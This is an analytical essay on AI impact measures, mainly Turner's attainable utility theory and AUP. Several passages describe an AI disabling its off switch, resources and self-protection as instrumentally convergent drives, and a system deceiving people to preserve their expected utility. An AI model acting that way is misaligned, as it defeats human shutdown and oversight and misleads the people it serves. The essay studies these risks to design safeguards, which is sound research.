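# Would all goal-directed agents agree that impact means a change in power?

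## The claim and the assumptions it needs

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an action or event changes things. AI safety researchers want to use such rules to penalize AI systems for causing large changes, so that even a system with a badly chosen goal would do only limited harm. But first they must decide which changes are large. A broken vase, a lost job and a slight shift in the Moon's orbit are all changes, and ranking them by physical size alone would put the Moon's shift first and the lost job last.

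Alex Turner, an AI researcher who has written on the subject since 2018, proposed that the order has a natural basis. He says an event has impact on an agent when it changes how well the agent can get what it wants. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or a program. Some events matter only to agents with particular goals. Others, such as gaining money or dying, matter to nearly every agent that could experience them, because money and life help with nearly every goal. In this literature, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If Turner is right, humans, aliens and machines could all understand impact as a change in power without sharing any values.

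### Why researchers wanted a measure free of human values

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, began with goals that sound harmless. A powerful system with the goal of filtering spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one with the goal of curing a woman's cancer could kill her and destroy all her cells. Designers can add prohibitions, but the list has to grow with the system's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein instead proposed a general penalty in the form U = u − μR, where u is the score for the task, R is the measure of impact, and μ is the weight given to impact. They put an upper bound on u and none on R, so that success at the task could never offset an enormous impact. They measured impact against a world in which the system was never turned on.

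R is the difficult part. Every act physically changes everything in its future, because it moves particles and the differences compound. Armstrong and Levinstein remarked that it matters little if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but a great deal if the system escapes and eliminates all humans. A designer could distinguish the two cases by telling the system what people care about.

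Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, hoped to avoid that. His article *Low impact*, on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, uses the example of painting all cars pink. A low-impact system would not do the job with self-replicating nanomachines that kept replicating afterwards. To forbid such outcomes one by one, designers would have to say which features of the world are important, which is a value-laden question. Arbital's *Value-laden* defines a category as value-laden when an agent would need a lot of complicated information about human goals to identify it reliably. For example, a 5% rise in a thyroid hormone is probably not an important side effect of a cancer drug, but a 5% rise in serotonin that noticeably alters the patient's mood probably is. A system could know all the biochemistry and still not know which change a patient would mind.

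A boundary around every side effect might be much simpler to describe than a boundary around only the important ones. Arbital compares this to a library of all possible books, which holds less information than a library of one book because nobody has to specify which book to include. Yudkowsky hoped that "have fewer side effects" had a simple core of this kind, but conceded that nobody could yet state it. He found problems with the candidates he considered. If the system must affect as few things as possible, every action gets the maximum penalty, because even the twitch of a thumb has some minute gravitational effect on the far side of the galaxy. The penalty then no longer influences any choice. If the system must instead keep the world close to how it would have been had it done nothing, then after curing cancer it has a reason to kill people to keep the death rate steady. He also found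 it hard to write a rule that allows drivers to notice their pink cars but forbids the nanomachines to spread, without judging one consequence acceptable and the other bad, which brings human values back in.

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) concluded that an impact measure does need to refer to human preferences. They describe a system that discovers it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone alive would be a far smaller impact. Turner's proposal is an attempt to measure impact without relying on either physical size or human preferences.

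### What Turner asked of a measure in 2018

In 2018 Turner listed properties that a good impact measure should have. It should work with whatever goal the system has, and it should give roughly the same answer whether the system represents the world as atoms or as tables and chairs. It should also make no use of human values, because people want it as a safeguard in case they fail to teach a machine those values. A measure that relied on the same teaching would fail too. Turner added that a reliable measure of *bad* impact would fully solve the teaching problem, since a machine that minimised it would already have the right aims.

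Two other items on the list are directly relevant to whether all agents would agree. The measure should work in any computable environment, meaning any world whose rules a computer could in principle run. Turner explained this by imagining a definition of impact that humans would share with aliens, and even with intelligent automata inside the Game of Life. The game, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so a pattern that thinks is at least conceivable. It would know nothing of planets or vases, so a definition it shared with humans could not mention them.

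He also wanted impact to be a "natural kind", with a universal and crisply defined concept behind it. Philosophers use the term for categories that reflect divisions in the world, such as gold. Weeds are not a natural kind, because which plants count as weeds depends on what gardeners want.

Turner later withdrew the list as a way of grading impact measures and referred readers to *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of essays he had published under a pseudonym. The series keeps the idea that impact has a common element. He starts by asking why some things seem like big deals to us, and divides the answer in two. Value impact is a change that matters only to agents with particular goals, such as the ruin of a pebble collection for a robot that loves pebbles. Objective impact is a change that matters to "almost any agent in your shoes" (Turner, 2019, *Deducing Impact*), whatever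 its goals, such as an asteroid strike for those beneath it.

### Goals, attainable utility and power

One example can illustrate the few technical ideas the argument uses. Maria has the morning off work. She is at home, has a car outside and wants to go to the beach.

Decision theorists represent a goal as a function that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. A utility function may score a whole history of events. A reward function, the usual form in machine learning, scores each moment, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Maria's reward function gives 1 when she arrives at the beach, which ends the outing, and 0 until then.

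The standard model of her situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (at home with a working car, on the coast road, at the beach), the actions open to her in each state, transitions, a reward function and a discount rate. The transitions give the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on her current state and action, not on anything earlier. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full size.

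Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from where it now stands, if it acted as well as it could. For a reward function R and a starting state s₀ it is the largest value, over all the policies the agent could follow, of the expected sum

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where a policy is a rule that names an action for every state. Let one step be half an hour and let γ be 0.9. The beach is two steps away by car, so Maria's attainable utility is 0.9², or 0.81. Then the car will not start. The bus takes five steps, and 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. She has lost no reward, since she had not yet earned any, but her attainable utility has dropped by 0.22. Turner compares the difference to that between the dollars a person has and the further dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

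The calculation uses the agent's beliefs. Until Maria turns the key, she still believes she can make the two-step drive, and the drop comes when she learns otherwise. Turner adds that impact depends on a difference from what the agent expected. If she had known since yesterday that the battery was dead, the silent engine would have had no impact on her this morning.

The same breakdown affects other things she might have wanted. Her sister's house is two steps away by car and four by bus, so the attainable utility of a visit falls from 0.81 to about 0.66. The café on the corner is one step away on foot and stays at 0.9. A working car raises attainable utility for many goals and leaves some unchanged, which is what we mean informally when we say it gives her power. Turner and his co-authors later defined a formal quantity, POWER, by averaging over a chosen collection of goals.

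Turner also used these ideas to design attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. A household robot under AUP would lose points for disabling the car. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts the weight of the penalty as the system runs. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, a comparison that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as common among methods for avoiding side effects.

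The last idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. He explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that they would seek resources because most goals require matter and computation, and more of either usually allows a better outcome.

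Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form. He argued that certain things are instrumentally valuable, meaning that they would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. With mature technology, he argued, space, time, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had made 32. But the thesis concerns means that the agent itself can use, and Bostrom did not think that every useful invention is useful to everybody. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms, for example, may have had good instrumental reasons, since the looms threatened to make their skills worthless.

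### The argument in five steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that humans, aliens and machines would agree about impact.

1. An event has impact on an agent when it changes the agent's attainable utility.
2. Resources and options raise attainable utility for almost every goal.
3. So a shift in power affects almost every agent in that position.
4. Intelligent agents can see this.
5. So they would agree that impact is change in power.

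Step 1 is a definition, and others are possible. One could instead define impact as the number of objects an event alters, or the number of states of the world it makes unreachable. Step 1 also defines impact relative to an agent, so two agents may assign different impacts to the same event without either being mistaken.

Step 2 requires most of the argument's assumptions, because "almost every goal" presupposes a way of counting goals. There are infinitely many goals, so a proportion of them has no meaning until each goal is given a weight. The literature calls the set of goals, together with these weights, a goal distribution. If most of the weight falls on goals of reaching places within walking distance of Maria's house, her car hardly matters. The layout of the environment also matters. In a town where the bus is as quick as the car, the breakdown changes little under any goal distribution.

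The claim would be false without the phrase "in that position" in step 3, because a stranger in another country loses nothing when Maria's battery dies. The word "almost" makes an exception for agents to whom every outcome is equally good, since nothing can raise or lower their prospects. Turner sets these agents aside because they would hardly do anything and because he expects them to have very little weight in any reasonable distribution.

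Step 4 draws on Bostrom, who held that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what is instrumentally valuable. He was writing about an agent's reasons for its own actions. The argument here also requires the agent to see that the same event would matter to others with quite different goals. Step 5 then assumes that agents who have all seen this would make it central to their concept of impact.

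### Three strengths of agreement

The word "agree" in step 5 has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, agents agree on *which* events are impactful. Someone going to the beach and someone going to the sister's house would both think that the breakdown matters and that a change in the bus's colour does not.

Agents would find it harder to agree on *how large* the impacts are. The first traveller loses 0.22 from the breakdown and the second loses 0.15. These numbers also depend on the choice of scale. If the beach were worth 2 instead of 1, the first traveller would make the same choices, but the loss would double. To agree on sizes, agents therefore need a common scale and a rule for combining the effects on different goals.

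On the strongest reading, agents agree that "impact" *means* a change in power. Two agents could give the same verdict and the same number for every event and still have different concepts of impact. Similarly, all triangles with equal sides have equal angles, but "has equal sides" and "has equal angles" do not mean the same thing. An agent might consider only its own prospects and never think about power in general, yet give verdicts that match every change in power.

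How strong the agreement about impact must be depends on its use. Yudkowsky suggested that an impact measure might at least alert human operators to a plan's largest effects, and a rough ordering of effects would be enough for that. The penalty R in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula has to be a number, because the system subtracts it from its score for the task. Turner's remark about aliens and automata concerned a shared definition, which requires agreement on meaning.

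## Evidence from thought experiments and ordinary language

Turner first used thought experiments to support defining impact by attainable utility. In *Reframing Impact*, he asks readers to imagine events from several points of view, judge how big a deal each would be, and look for the rule behind their judgments. He later added an argument based on ordinary words for power.

### The cases and the definition

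XYZ is a robot on the planet Pebblia and belongs to the Pebblehoarders, who care about collections of pebbles. One day every pebble turns into a block of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders regard as worthless. Turner compares XYZ's despair to what a human would feel watching the Earth shatter. A human visitor to Pebblia would barely react to the obsidian. The physical event is the same for both, so their reactions must differ because they value different things.

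In the next case, humans learn that someone is torturing people on a distant planet called Iniron. They feel a pull to help, although nothing has changed in their own lives. XYZ does not care. Turner writes that even if XYZ lived on Iniron, it would only wonder how the situation affected its own concerns.

The asteroid case varies position as well as values. An asteroid strikes the Earth, and Turner asks how much this matters to a human and to XYZ, first if they are on Earth and then if they are on Pebblia. On Earth it matters to both, because a dead robot cannot hoard pebbles. On Pebblia the human still mourns, but XYZ has lost nothing. From these judgments Turner derives an equation:

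impact = value impact + objective impact

The human on Pebblia experiences only value impact, and XYZ on Earth experiences only objective impact. Most everyday events involve both. Someone who gets promoted may care about the new position itself, which is value impact, and will also have more money, which is objective impact.

Turner uses a traffic jam to show that position matters in small events too. The jam is a big deal to commuters who are running late and to hardly anyone else. In his last case, the sun explodes. This would matter to almost any agent on Earth, but an alien on a distant world would see only a bright star. Turner also uses this case to show that expectations matter. If everyone had grown up believing that the sun was about to explode, learning that it was not would be momentous.

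Readers then get fifteen minutes to find one everyday sentence that explains all the cases. In *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner answers by defining impact as a change in one's ability to get what one wants. In these cases, XYZ can no longer get pebbles, and the late commuter can no longer get to work on time.

The definition leaves open how to measure the size of an impact. One reader suggested using the percentage change from what the agent expected, which would make different agents easier to compare. Another objected that percentages give odd results. A fall in utility from 100 to 1 is a 99% drop and a fall from 1 to 0 is a 100% drop, yet an agent should use far more resources to prevent the fall from 100.

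### The argument against measuring changes in the world

Most earlier researchers, including Turner himself, had looked for impact in the state of the world. In early 2018 he thought that impact was closely related to changes in the identities of objects, as when a vase becomes shards. He later gave himself three minutes to find counterexamples, and his list includes losing one's keys, being locked in a room, failing a crucial exam and going blind. Events like these can badly damage a person's prospects without changing the identity of any object around them.

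Conversely, a change can be enormous without mattering to us. TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, gives the example of jumbling stars that nobody will ever be able to reach. Ricardo Meneghin, a reader of the essay, doubted that the example was fair to the rival view. He argued that an agent compares states of its internal picture of the world, not complete physical descriptions of the universe. A useful picture would give almost no weight to unreachable stars or displaced air and a great deal to humans, so a measure of change in that picture would match our intuitions "for free".

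Turner's essay replies to a similar suggestion, arguing that if we weight each change by how much we care about it, we have restated his theory with extra steps. That seems right, if limited, since Meneghin's agent gives weight to whatever affects its utility. This weighting also means that Meneghin's measure would not be neutral between goals, because a Pebblehoarder would weight its picture of the world toward pebbles.

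Turner's other two cases concern an agent's ontology, the set of things it believes the world consists of. If feelings of impact came from comparing the world before and after an event, the comparison would use either the person's current ontology or some fixed one.

He argues against a comparison in the current ontology by asking readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. He predicts that the bonus would feel the same as it does to someone who knows about atoms. But a person who knows no physics still believes in money, rent and employers, so a measure that counted changes in those things would also give the same answer in both cases. The thought experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against measures defined on particles than against measures defined on everyday objects.

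Turner uses the example of an ontological crisis to argue against the idea that people judge impact using a fixed ontology. In such a crisis, a new picture of the world seems to leave no room for something a person values. For example, a student reads a physics textbook and concludes that love cannot exist because there are only particles. If the student's ontology were fixed, their sense of what is a big deal should not change. Turner says that it becomes very uncertain, because the student no longer knows whether anything is worth attaining. His evidence is a crisis of his own two years earlier. He remembers being unsure what was a big deal during the crisis, and his sense of impact went back to normal when it ended.

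Kaj Sotala, who had written about such crises before, instead suspects that people's deepest values are feelings, such as being loved or being safe, and that most crises do not change these values. He sees concepts as tools for getting more of those feelings. For example, we group together situations where a pile of money is a few steps away because we can act on them in much the same way. A pile on the Moon and a pile near Alpha Centauri both count as out of reach, so moving the money from one place to the other has little impact. In his view, the student still wants love but no longer knows where to find it. This is compatible with Turner's theory, since people who do not know how to get what they want cannot tell whether an event has made that harder. But Turner was puzzled about how someone in a crisis could choose a new worldview by asking whether it would fulfil their values, when those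 values seem undefined at that point.

The two approaches may be closer than the essay suggests. Turner has proved that in one simple class of models, the structure of the environment and the attainable utilities of all goals determine each other. The remaining dispute is whether people consult the structure or the attainable utilities when they judge that something is a big deal.

### How much of impact is a change in power

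The torture on Iniron is a problem for the claim that impact means a change in power. The news matters a great deal to humans who hear it, even though they have the same money, health and freedom as before. An agent with different goals in the same position would have lost nothing. So by Turner's own equation, power can account only for objective impact. XYZ could understand that the news was bad for humans only if it knew what humans value.

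This matters for the hope of measuring impact without reference to human values. The commenter riceissa pointed out that an AI system would need a detailed understanding of those values to identify high-impact actions in Turner's sense. Turner replied that the theory describes why people find things impactful and is not yet a proposal for what to build. He then hinted at his solution by asking whether goal-directed AI systems would also have a reason to harm Pebblehoarders. If such systems do their worst damage by taking power from others, a safeguard against that would protect both humans and Pebblehoarders, and its designers could ignore value impact.

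The division into two parts is also less clean than the equation suggests. One reader described how it felt to win a place on a PhD programme at Berkeley. The place mattered to him because it helped with goals he happened to have, such as learning about AI alignment and spending time with friends in the area. He did not value being a student there for its own sake, and the place was not useful to every possible agent. He compared it to a non-transferable $100 voucher for a chain of video game shops, which gives options only to people who want what the shops sell.

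Another reader asked where to draw the line between the two kinds of impact. Turner declined to draw one, saying he expected any natural event to affect either a very small or a very large share of agents. The exceptions he could think of were contrived, such as a device that shuts down every agent whose goal, written as code, begins with a zero.

Turner's own example of a flood fits this expectation badly. When the ocean submerges a forest, deer become less likely to survive there and fish become more likely to. Both have the same goal and are in the same place, so they disagree because their bodies differ. Turner accepts this, and names capabilities, goals, vantage point and knowledge as reasons why one event affects agents differently. A human and a waterproof machine in that forest would disagree in much the same way. So when Turner says that an objective impact matters to almost any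 agent "in your shoes", the phrase must cover having your body and abilities. Requiring agents to be more like you makes the claim safer, but also less informative about aliens and machines, whose bodies and abilities may be nothing like ours.

Resources also vary in usefulness from place to place. Hills full of ore do not help settlers whose tools cannot extract it, and banknotes would be little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. Turner treats this as support for his view, because a theory of impact based on the state of the world does not easily explain why the same $100 bill matters so much to the person who finds it and not at all to someone on another planet.

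Turner's reply that agents indifferent between all outcomes are rare has a simple mathematical basis. If a world has three possible outcomes and each receives a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance that all three values are equal is zero. But an agent can prefer some outcomes to others and still be unaffected by most events. Maria's reward function distinguishes only between reaching the beach and not reaching it. The asteroid would stop her, but losing her savings would not, as long as the car still ran.

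### Perceived and real changes

The people on Iniron were suffering before anyone on Earth heard of them. The news changed what humans believed about their chances of getting the world they wanted, but not the chances themselves. The impact people feel therefore depends on their beliefs, which can be false.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an exchange with TurnTrout that a utility function takes its inputs from an agent's model of the world, which may contain things that do not exist. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. Suppose an AI system has to preserve these people's attainable utility. It could preserve the utility they *expect* to attain, written E[u(X)], where X stands for the things in their model. But then any action that convinced them that the ghosts were happy would count as a success, so the system would have a reason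 to deceive them. Or it could try to preserve u(X) itself, the happiness of the actual ghosts, but it is unclear what the system should do in that case because there are no ghosts.

Turner agreed and gave another example, in which a person is about to drive off a cliff and will soon realize it. That realization would sharply lower their estimate of what they can attain, so a system that protected the estimate would distract them. He conceded that, because of such confusions, his formalisms were not good enough to give to a system as an explicit objective.

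There is a further gap between felt impact and power. In a technical note, Turner matches felt impact to a quantity from reinforcement learning called the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the future reward the agent expected before a step, r is the reward it receives during the step, and V(s′) is the future reward it expects afterwards. If Maria plans to take the bus, and we ignore the moment it takes to turn a key, her δ is 0 + 0.59 − 0.81, or −0.22. Suppose instead that she dislikes buses and knows she will go back to bed. She could still attain 0.59, but she now expects 0, so her felt loss is 0.81. Turner noted that people seem to judge by what they expect to do, and that nobody knows how to formalise how they form those expectations. Two people with the same goal and options could therefore feel very different impacts from the same event, even though it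 changed their power equally.

### Words for power

On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Turner defended his notion of power partly with what he called linguistic evidence. The French word *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". He took this as a sign that people's concept of power includes the ability to do things. Speleotrove's *poder*, an entry in an online guide to Spanish, gives the same two meanings for the Spanish word and traces both to the Latin *posse*, "to be able", which is also related to the English word "potent".

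French and Spanish both descend from Latin, so the two words are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. The Spanish noun also means "authority", which usually involves other people, and social scientists tend to emphasise that side of power. In *On power and empowerment*, Pratto (2020) says that the most common theories treat power as a relation between people, so many experiments let participants control what happens to others. She uses "empowerment" for being able to achieve one's goals, which is much nearer to what Turner means by power.

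The choice of word matters when everyone's situation changes together. If a new medicine gives every citizen ten more healthy years, each can achieve more and so gains power in Turner's sense. An agent with the relational concept of power could say that power had not shifted, because nobody gained control over anybody else, and might still regard the medicine as a very big deal. Turner could avoid the dispute by speaking only of the ability to achieve goals, but then the linguistic evidence would no longer help him, because it concerns what people mean by "power", not "impact".

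### A definition or a finding about people

Some readers of *Attainable Utility Theory* offered cases in which an event felt impactful to them without changing what anyone could attain. One, posting as Slider, imagined a taxi driver who has no preference between destinations. When a customer gives an address, the driver's plans for the next hour change completely, but his prospects are no better or worse. Turner replied that how much plans change is a reasonable thing to study, but was not his subject. When he imagined being the driver, hearing the address felt like learning something and did not feel impactful in the way he meant.

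Another reader imagined a planet of aliens whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by the reader's own moral standards. No one on Earth can reach or influence it. He then learns that something has vaporised the planet. By construction, this is neither good nor bad and changes no plans, yet he thought it would feel like a big deal. He suggested that the feeling is a rough proxy for effects on our values, and that artificial cases can trigger it by mistake. Turner said that under those assumptions the event did not feel impactful to him at all.

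In both exchanges, the reader reports a feeling of impact and Turner classifies it as a different feeling. He acknowledged that he was trying to define a feeling by examples and could not check which feeling a reader had in mind. At the start of the series, he had asked readers with another conception of impact to set it aside and consider whether his made sense as a "thing-to-call-'impact'". He was partly asking them to adopt a definition, which counterexamples cannot refute.

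One reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* had trouble seeing how the claim was not tautological. If "big deal" means something that affects whether we get what we want, the theory adds nothing new. Turner agreed that the claim is tautological, but said it was valuable because it pointed out what almost all earlier writing on impact had overlooked: we want an AI system to leave us able to get what we want. As an example, he chose an earlier article more or less at random, and its first paragraph described the problem as disruption of the agent's environment.

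Yet at the end of the series, Turner gave a 95% probability to the statement that attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted, the highest of the seven probabilities he listed. A tautology wouldn't need a probability, so this must be a claim about human psychology that could be false. If the taxi driver's sense that the address mattered is the same feeling that people have about a lost job, then the theory misdescribes that feeling.

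The evidence for the psychological claim is thin, consisting mainly of Turner's own reactions to his examples. He also questioned friends and tried out the first part of the series on about 20 people. He said the intuitions worked for them, but did not report what he asked or how they answered. A few readers posted their solutions to the fifteen-minute exercise, and some came close to his. One defined impact as how much certainty about an event changes expected utility. Another defined it as how much an agent must do differently to reach its goals, which would make the taxi driver's address impactful after all. A third tied it to surprise. At least two of these readers had already met Turner's ideas, so their answers were not independent of his. Turner warned that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like him, and said that human universals would be a bonus, since his aim was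 to find an impact measure.

In a comment on Turner's essay, Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, questioned whether analysing the English word "impact" was the right way to gather evidence. He suggested starting from situations in which an AI system might do something undesirable and looking for what they have in common. Turner replied that he had started from intuitions mostly for ease of explanation, because they were clear and led to the behaviour people want from a low-impact system. He said he would have taken another route if they had been misleading.

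A survey of human intuitions could not show what an alien would think. Turner invented XYZ, and his predictions of its reactions follow from the goal he gave it. To show that the same events would affect both such an agent and a human, he needed an argument that did not depend on anyone's feelings.

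## The first formal argument: one action changes many goals at once

Turner published *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) a year before the essays about Pebblia. In it, he turned attainable utility preservation into a formula and proved that an agent cannot change its prospects for one goal without changing them for another. He also comes closest there to claiming that all agents would agree about impact.

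### How the penalty works

The agent in the essay takes an action at each time step and then receives an observation. A goal is a utility function u that gives any sequence of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. TurnTrout includes every such function that a computer could in principle evaluate. One might reward seeing as much blue as possible, and another might reward pressing a button on every third step. Because the functions refer only to what the agent does and perceives, designers don't have to decide whether the world consists of atoms or of tables and chairs.

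Suppose the agent takes action a now. Its attainable value Q_u(a) is its attainable utility for u after that action, counted over a fixed number of further steps. Turner compares this with Q_u(∅), where ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and adds up the differences:

Penalty(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) · |Q_u(∅) − Q_u(a)|

The sum runs over all computable goals. Turner does not define ℓ(u), but from the context it is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes u. Each additional bit halves a goal's weight, so a goal with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program. The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so a robot is penalized for acquiring a fleet of cars as well as for wrecking the one it has.

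For plans with several steps, Turner penalizes each action separately. If a robot plans to open a door, cross the room and sit down, the penalty for crossing comes from comparing a future where it opens the door and waits for two steps with one where it opens the door, crosses and waits for one step. Delayed effects of an action still count because the futures are compared after the waiting.

The formula also needs a unit. Turner gives the agent a device that makes one paperclip with a tiny amount of energy, and uses the penalty for making that paperclip as the unit of impact. Designers allow the agent a budget of N units. The agent divides each penalty by N units and maximizes its goal's score minus the result. The score can never exceed 1, so the agent never takes an action whose penalty is greater than N units.

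This gives Turner a way for agents to agree on the size of an impact. All the goals use a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights determine how to combine them. But the agents would also have to accept those weights.

### Paint and a closet

Turner's smallest example has a robot standing beside a bucket of paint, with a closet behind a one-way door. The robot can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the next square, or enter the closet permanently. He replaces the infinite list of goals with four, each weighted 1/4. The table gives the attainable value of each goal after each action.

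| Goal | Do nothing | Paint | Enter closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square is painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The square is not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot is in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot is not in the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Painting ruins one goal, so its penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet ruins two, so its penalty is 1/2. Turner sets the unit of impact at 1/2 and the budget at one unit, so painting uses half a unit and entering the closet uses a whole one. The robot's own goal is a painted square, so painting earns it 1 − 1/2, or 1/2. Doing nothing earns 0 and entering the closet earns −1, so the robot paints the square and then stops.

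Agents with these four goals would disagree about the paint. It is a disaster for the agent that wants a clean square, but the other three lose nothing. Their average loss is 1/4, which matches none of their individual losses.

The ranking of the two actions also depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose a designer adds the goals of keeping the bucket upright and keeping it full, and gives all six goals equal weight. Painting now ruins three of the six, for a penalty of 1/2, while entering the closet still ruins two, for a penalty of 1/3. Painting now counts as the larger impact, although the room and the robot haven't changed.

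In another of Turner's examples, the attainable values of all the goals on the list do change in the same direction and by the same amount, which is the pattern Turner needs for objective impact. A robot can stand in any of three squares, and each of its three goals is to be in one of them. It believes that a person is 95% likely to switch it off, after which it can achieve nothing. If it disables the switch, all three attainable values rise from 0 to 1 in those 95% of cases, so the penalty is 0.95.

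Part of that unanimity, however, comes from Turner's requirement that every utility function assign 0 to an empty record, which is what the agent receives when it is off. This excludes agents that would prefer to be off and agents that have finished their task and no longer mind being off. The size of the impact also depends on the robot's beliefs. If it thought there was only a 0.1% chance that the person would switch it off, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 0.001, which is 950 times smaller.

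### No free attainable utility

Turner called his theorem "no free attainable utility". If an action, compared with doing nothing, changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, then it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal.

Turner's proof starts with the case where the agent's prospects improve. The agent can always choose its own actions, so he reasons that the improvement must come from what it will observe. The action must therefore raise the probability of some observation that scores high under the agent's goal. Any other goal under which this observation scores high also becomes more attainable, and at least one such goal must exist among the computable ones. He treats a loss the same way.

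A reader objected that "high-scoring" was undefined, and that an action might make a bad observation more likely along with the good one. The theorem is still true, and there is a much shorter proof. Halving every score in the agent's own utility function gives a different function whose attainable value is always half of the original's, so whenever one changes, the other does too.

The short proof also shows how weak the theorem is. An agent with the halved scores would make the same choices as the first agent, so the "different goal" may be the same goal on another scale. The theorem gives no reason to expect an effect on agents who want something else.

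The other goal also need not change by a similar amount or in the same direction. In an example from Turner's essay, four points, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, and an agent at C moves to B. It can now reach A in one step but can no longer reach D in one step, so the move helps if its goal is to reach A and hurts if its goal is to reach D.

Turner nevertheless wrote that he had defined instrumental convergence and opportunity cost and "proved their universality". He used "opportunity cost" to mean that an action closes off some outcomes, and "instrumental convergence" to mean that it opens up more. The theorem supports a modest version of this claim, that no agent can change its own prospects without affecting at least one other utility function. It does not show that any means are useful for most goals, which the argument for agreement requires. Later in the essay, Turner conceded that the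 theorem was not enough to show that his measure would meaningfully penalize every objectively impactful action.

### From simple reasons to shared reasons

To fill that gap, he offered an informal argument. Suppose we judge an action to be objectively impactful. Then our judgment does not rest on complex notions of value, so our reason for it is presumably simple. He argued that many other utility functions share simple reasons, so agents with those utility functions "would agree on the objective impact of the action", and the action receives a substantial penalty.

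Turner uses "simple" to mean low in Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A million zeros are simple because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits are complex because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

The argument's doubtful step is inferring that many goals depend on a fact because the fact is simple to specify. Suppose a piano string snaps and a robot can no longer hear middle C. A very short program could specify that note, but the other notes are just as simple to specify, and goals about them are unaffected. In the paint example, the goals of a painted square and a clean square concern the same simple fact, yet knocking over the bucket affects only one of them.

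Simplicity does guarantee a minimum penalty. If a goal that cares about middle C has a 20-bit program, its weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If snapping the string takes that goal from fully attainable to unattainable, the penalty is at least about a millionth. This is more than a goal with a longer program would guarantee, but it is far short of most of the total weight.

An event can also matter to almost everyone without being simple. Suppose a company loses the long random password to an account that holds all its money. No short program could produce the password, but the loss would hamper nearly anything the company might want to do. Turner could reply that the loss matters for a simple reason, which is that the company can no longer pay for things. That seems right, but the loss then affects so many goals mainly because of what money can do in that environment, rather than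 because the explanation is short.

The word "objective" also has two meanings. In this argument, an impact is objective if judging it requires no complex notions of value, so agreement among agents still needs an argument. In the later *Reframing Impact*, an impact is objective if it matters to almost any agent in that position, so agreement follows from the definition, even if judging the impact requires complex notions of value.

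### What the weights depend on

Program lengths depend on the programming language, and Turner did not specify one. The Pebblehoarders could design a language in which the single digit 0 is a complete program for valuing pebbles and every other program begins with 1. The pebble goal then has a weight of 1/2, at least as much as all other goals together. Turning pebbles into obsidian would be one of the largest impacts possible by this measure.

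Mathematicians usually answer worries of this kind by pointing out that an interpreter can run programs from one general-purpose language in another, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter. But each bit of difference in length changes a weight by a factor of two. If the interpreter between a human language and an alien one took 100 bits, human and alien penalties for the same action could differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

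They would still agree about which actions had no impact at all, because both languages give every computable goal some weight. But Turner expected most actions to shift the probability of shutdown at least very slightly, and each such shift changes the prospects of every goal that the agent could otherwise achieve to some degree. Almost every action would then have some impact, so this agreement is of little use when the question is how much impact an action has.

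The weights also favour very short programs, many of which would encode odd goals. TurnTrout sorted the computable utility functions into three types. The first type gives a constant score unless the agent is off. The second switches arbitrarily between 0 and 1 after one particular history. The third gives better scores for more effort. Resources clearly help with goals of the third type. An agent with a goal of the first type is indifferent to everything except shutdown, and the program for such a goal can be extremely short.

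Turner did not estimate how much weight each type receives, but he argued that an agent with more resources and a better vantage point should find it easier to obtain whatever observations a function rewards, if necessary by tampering with its own inputs. He also expected any general penalty for acting to cancel out, because making the reference paperclip would incur it too. Both arguments are plausible for a capable agent, but neither measures the share of goals that would change together. Other researchers later objected that goals chosen without regard to human concerns might be about things like the positions of air molecules.

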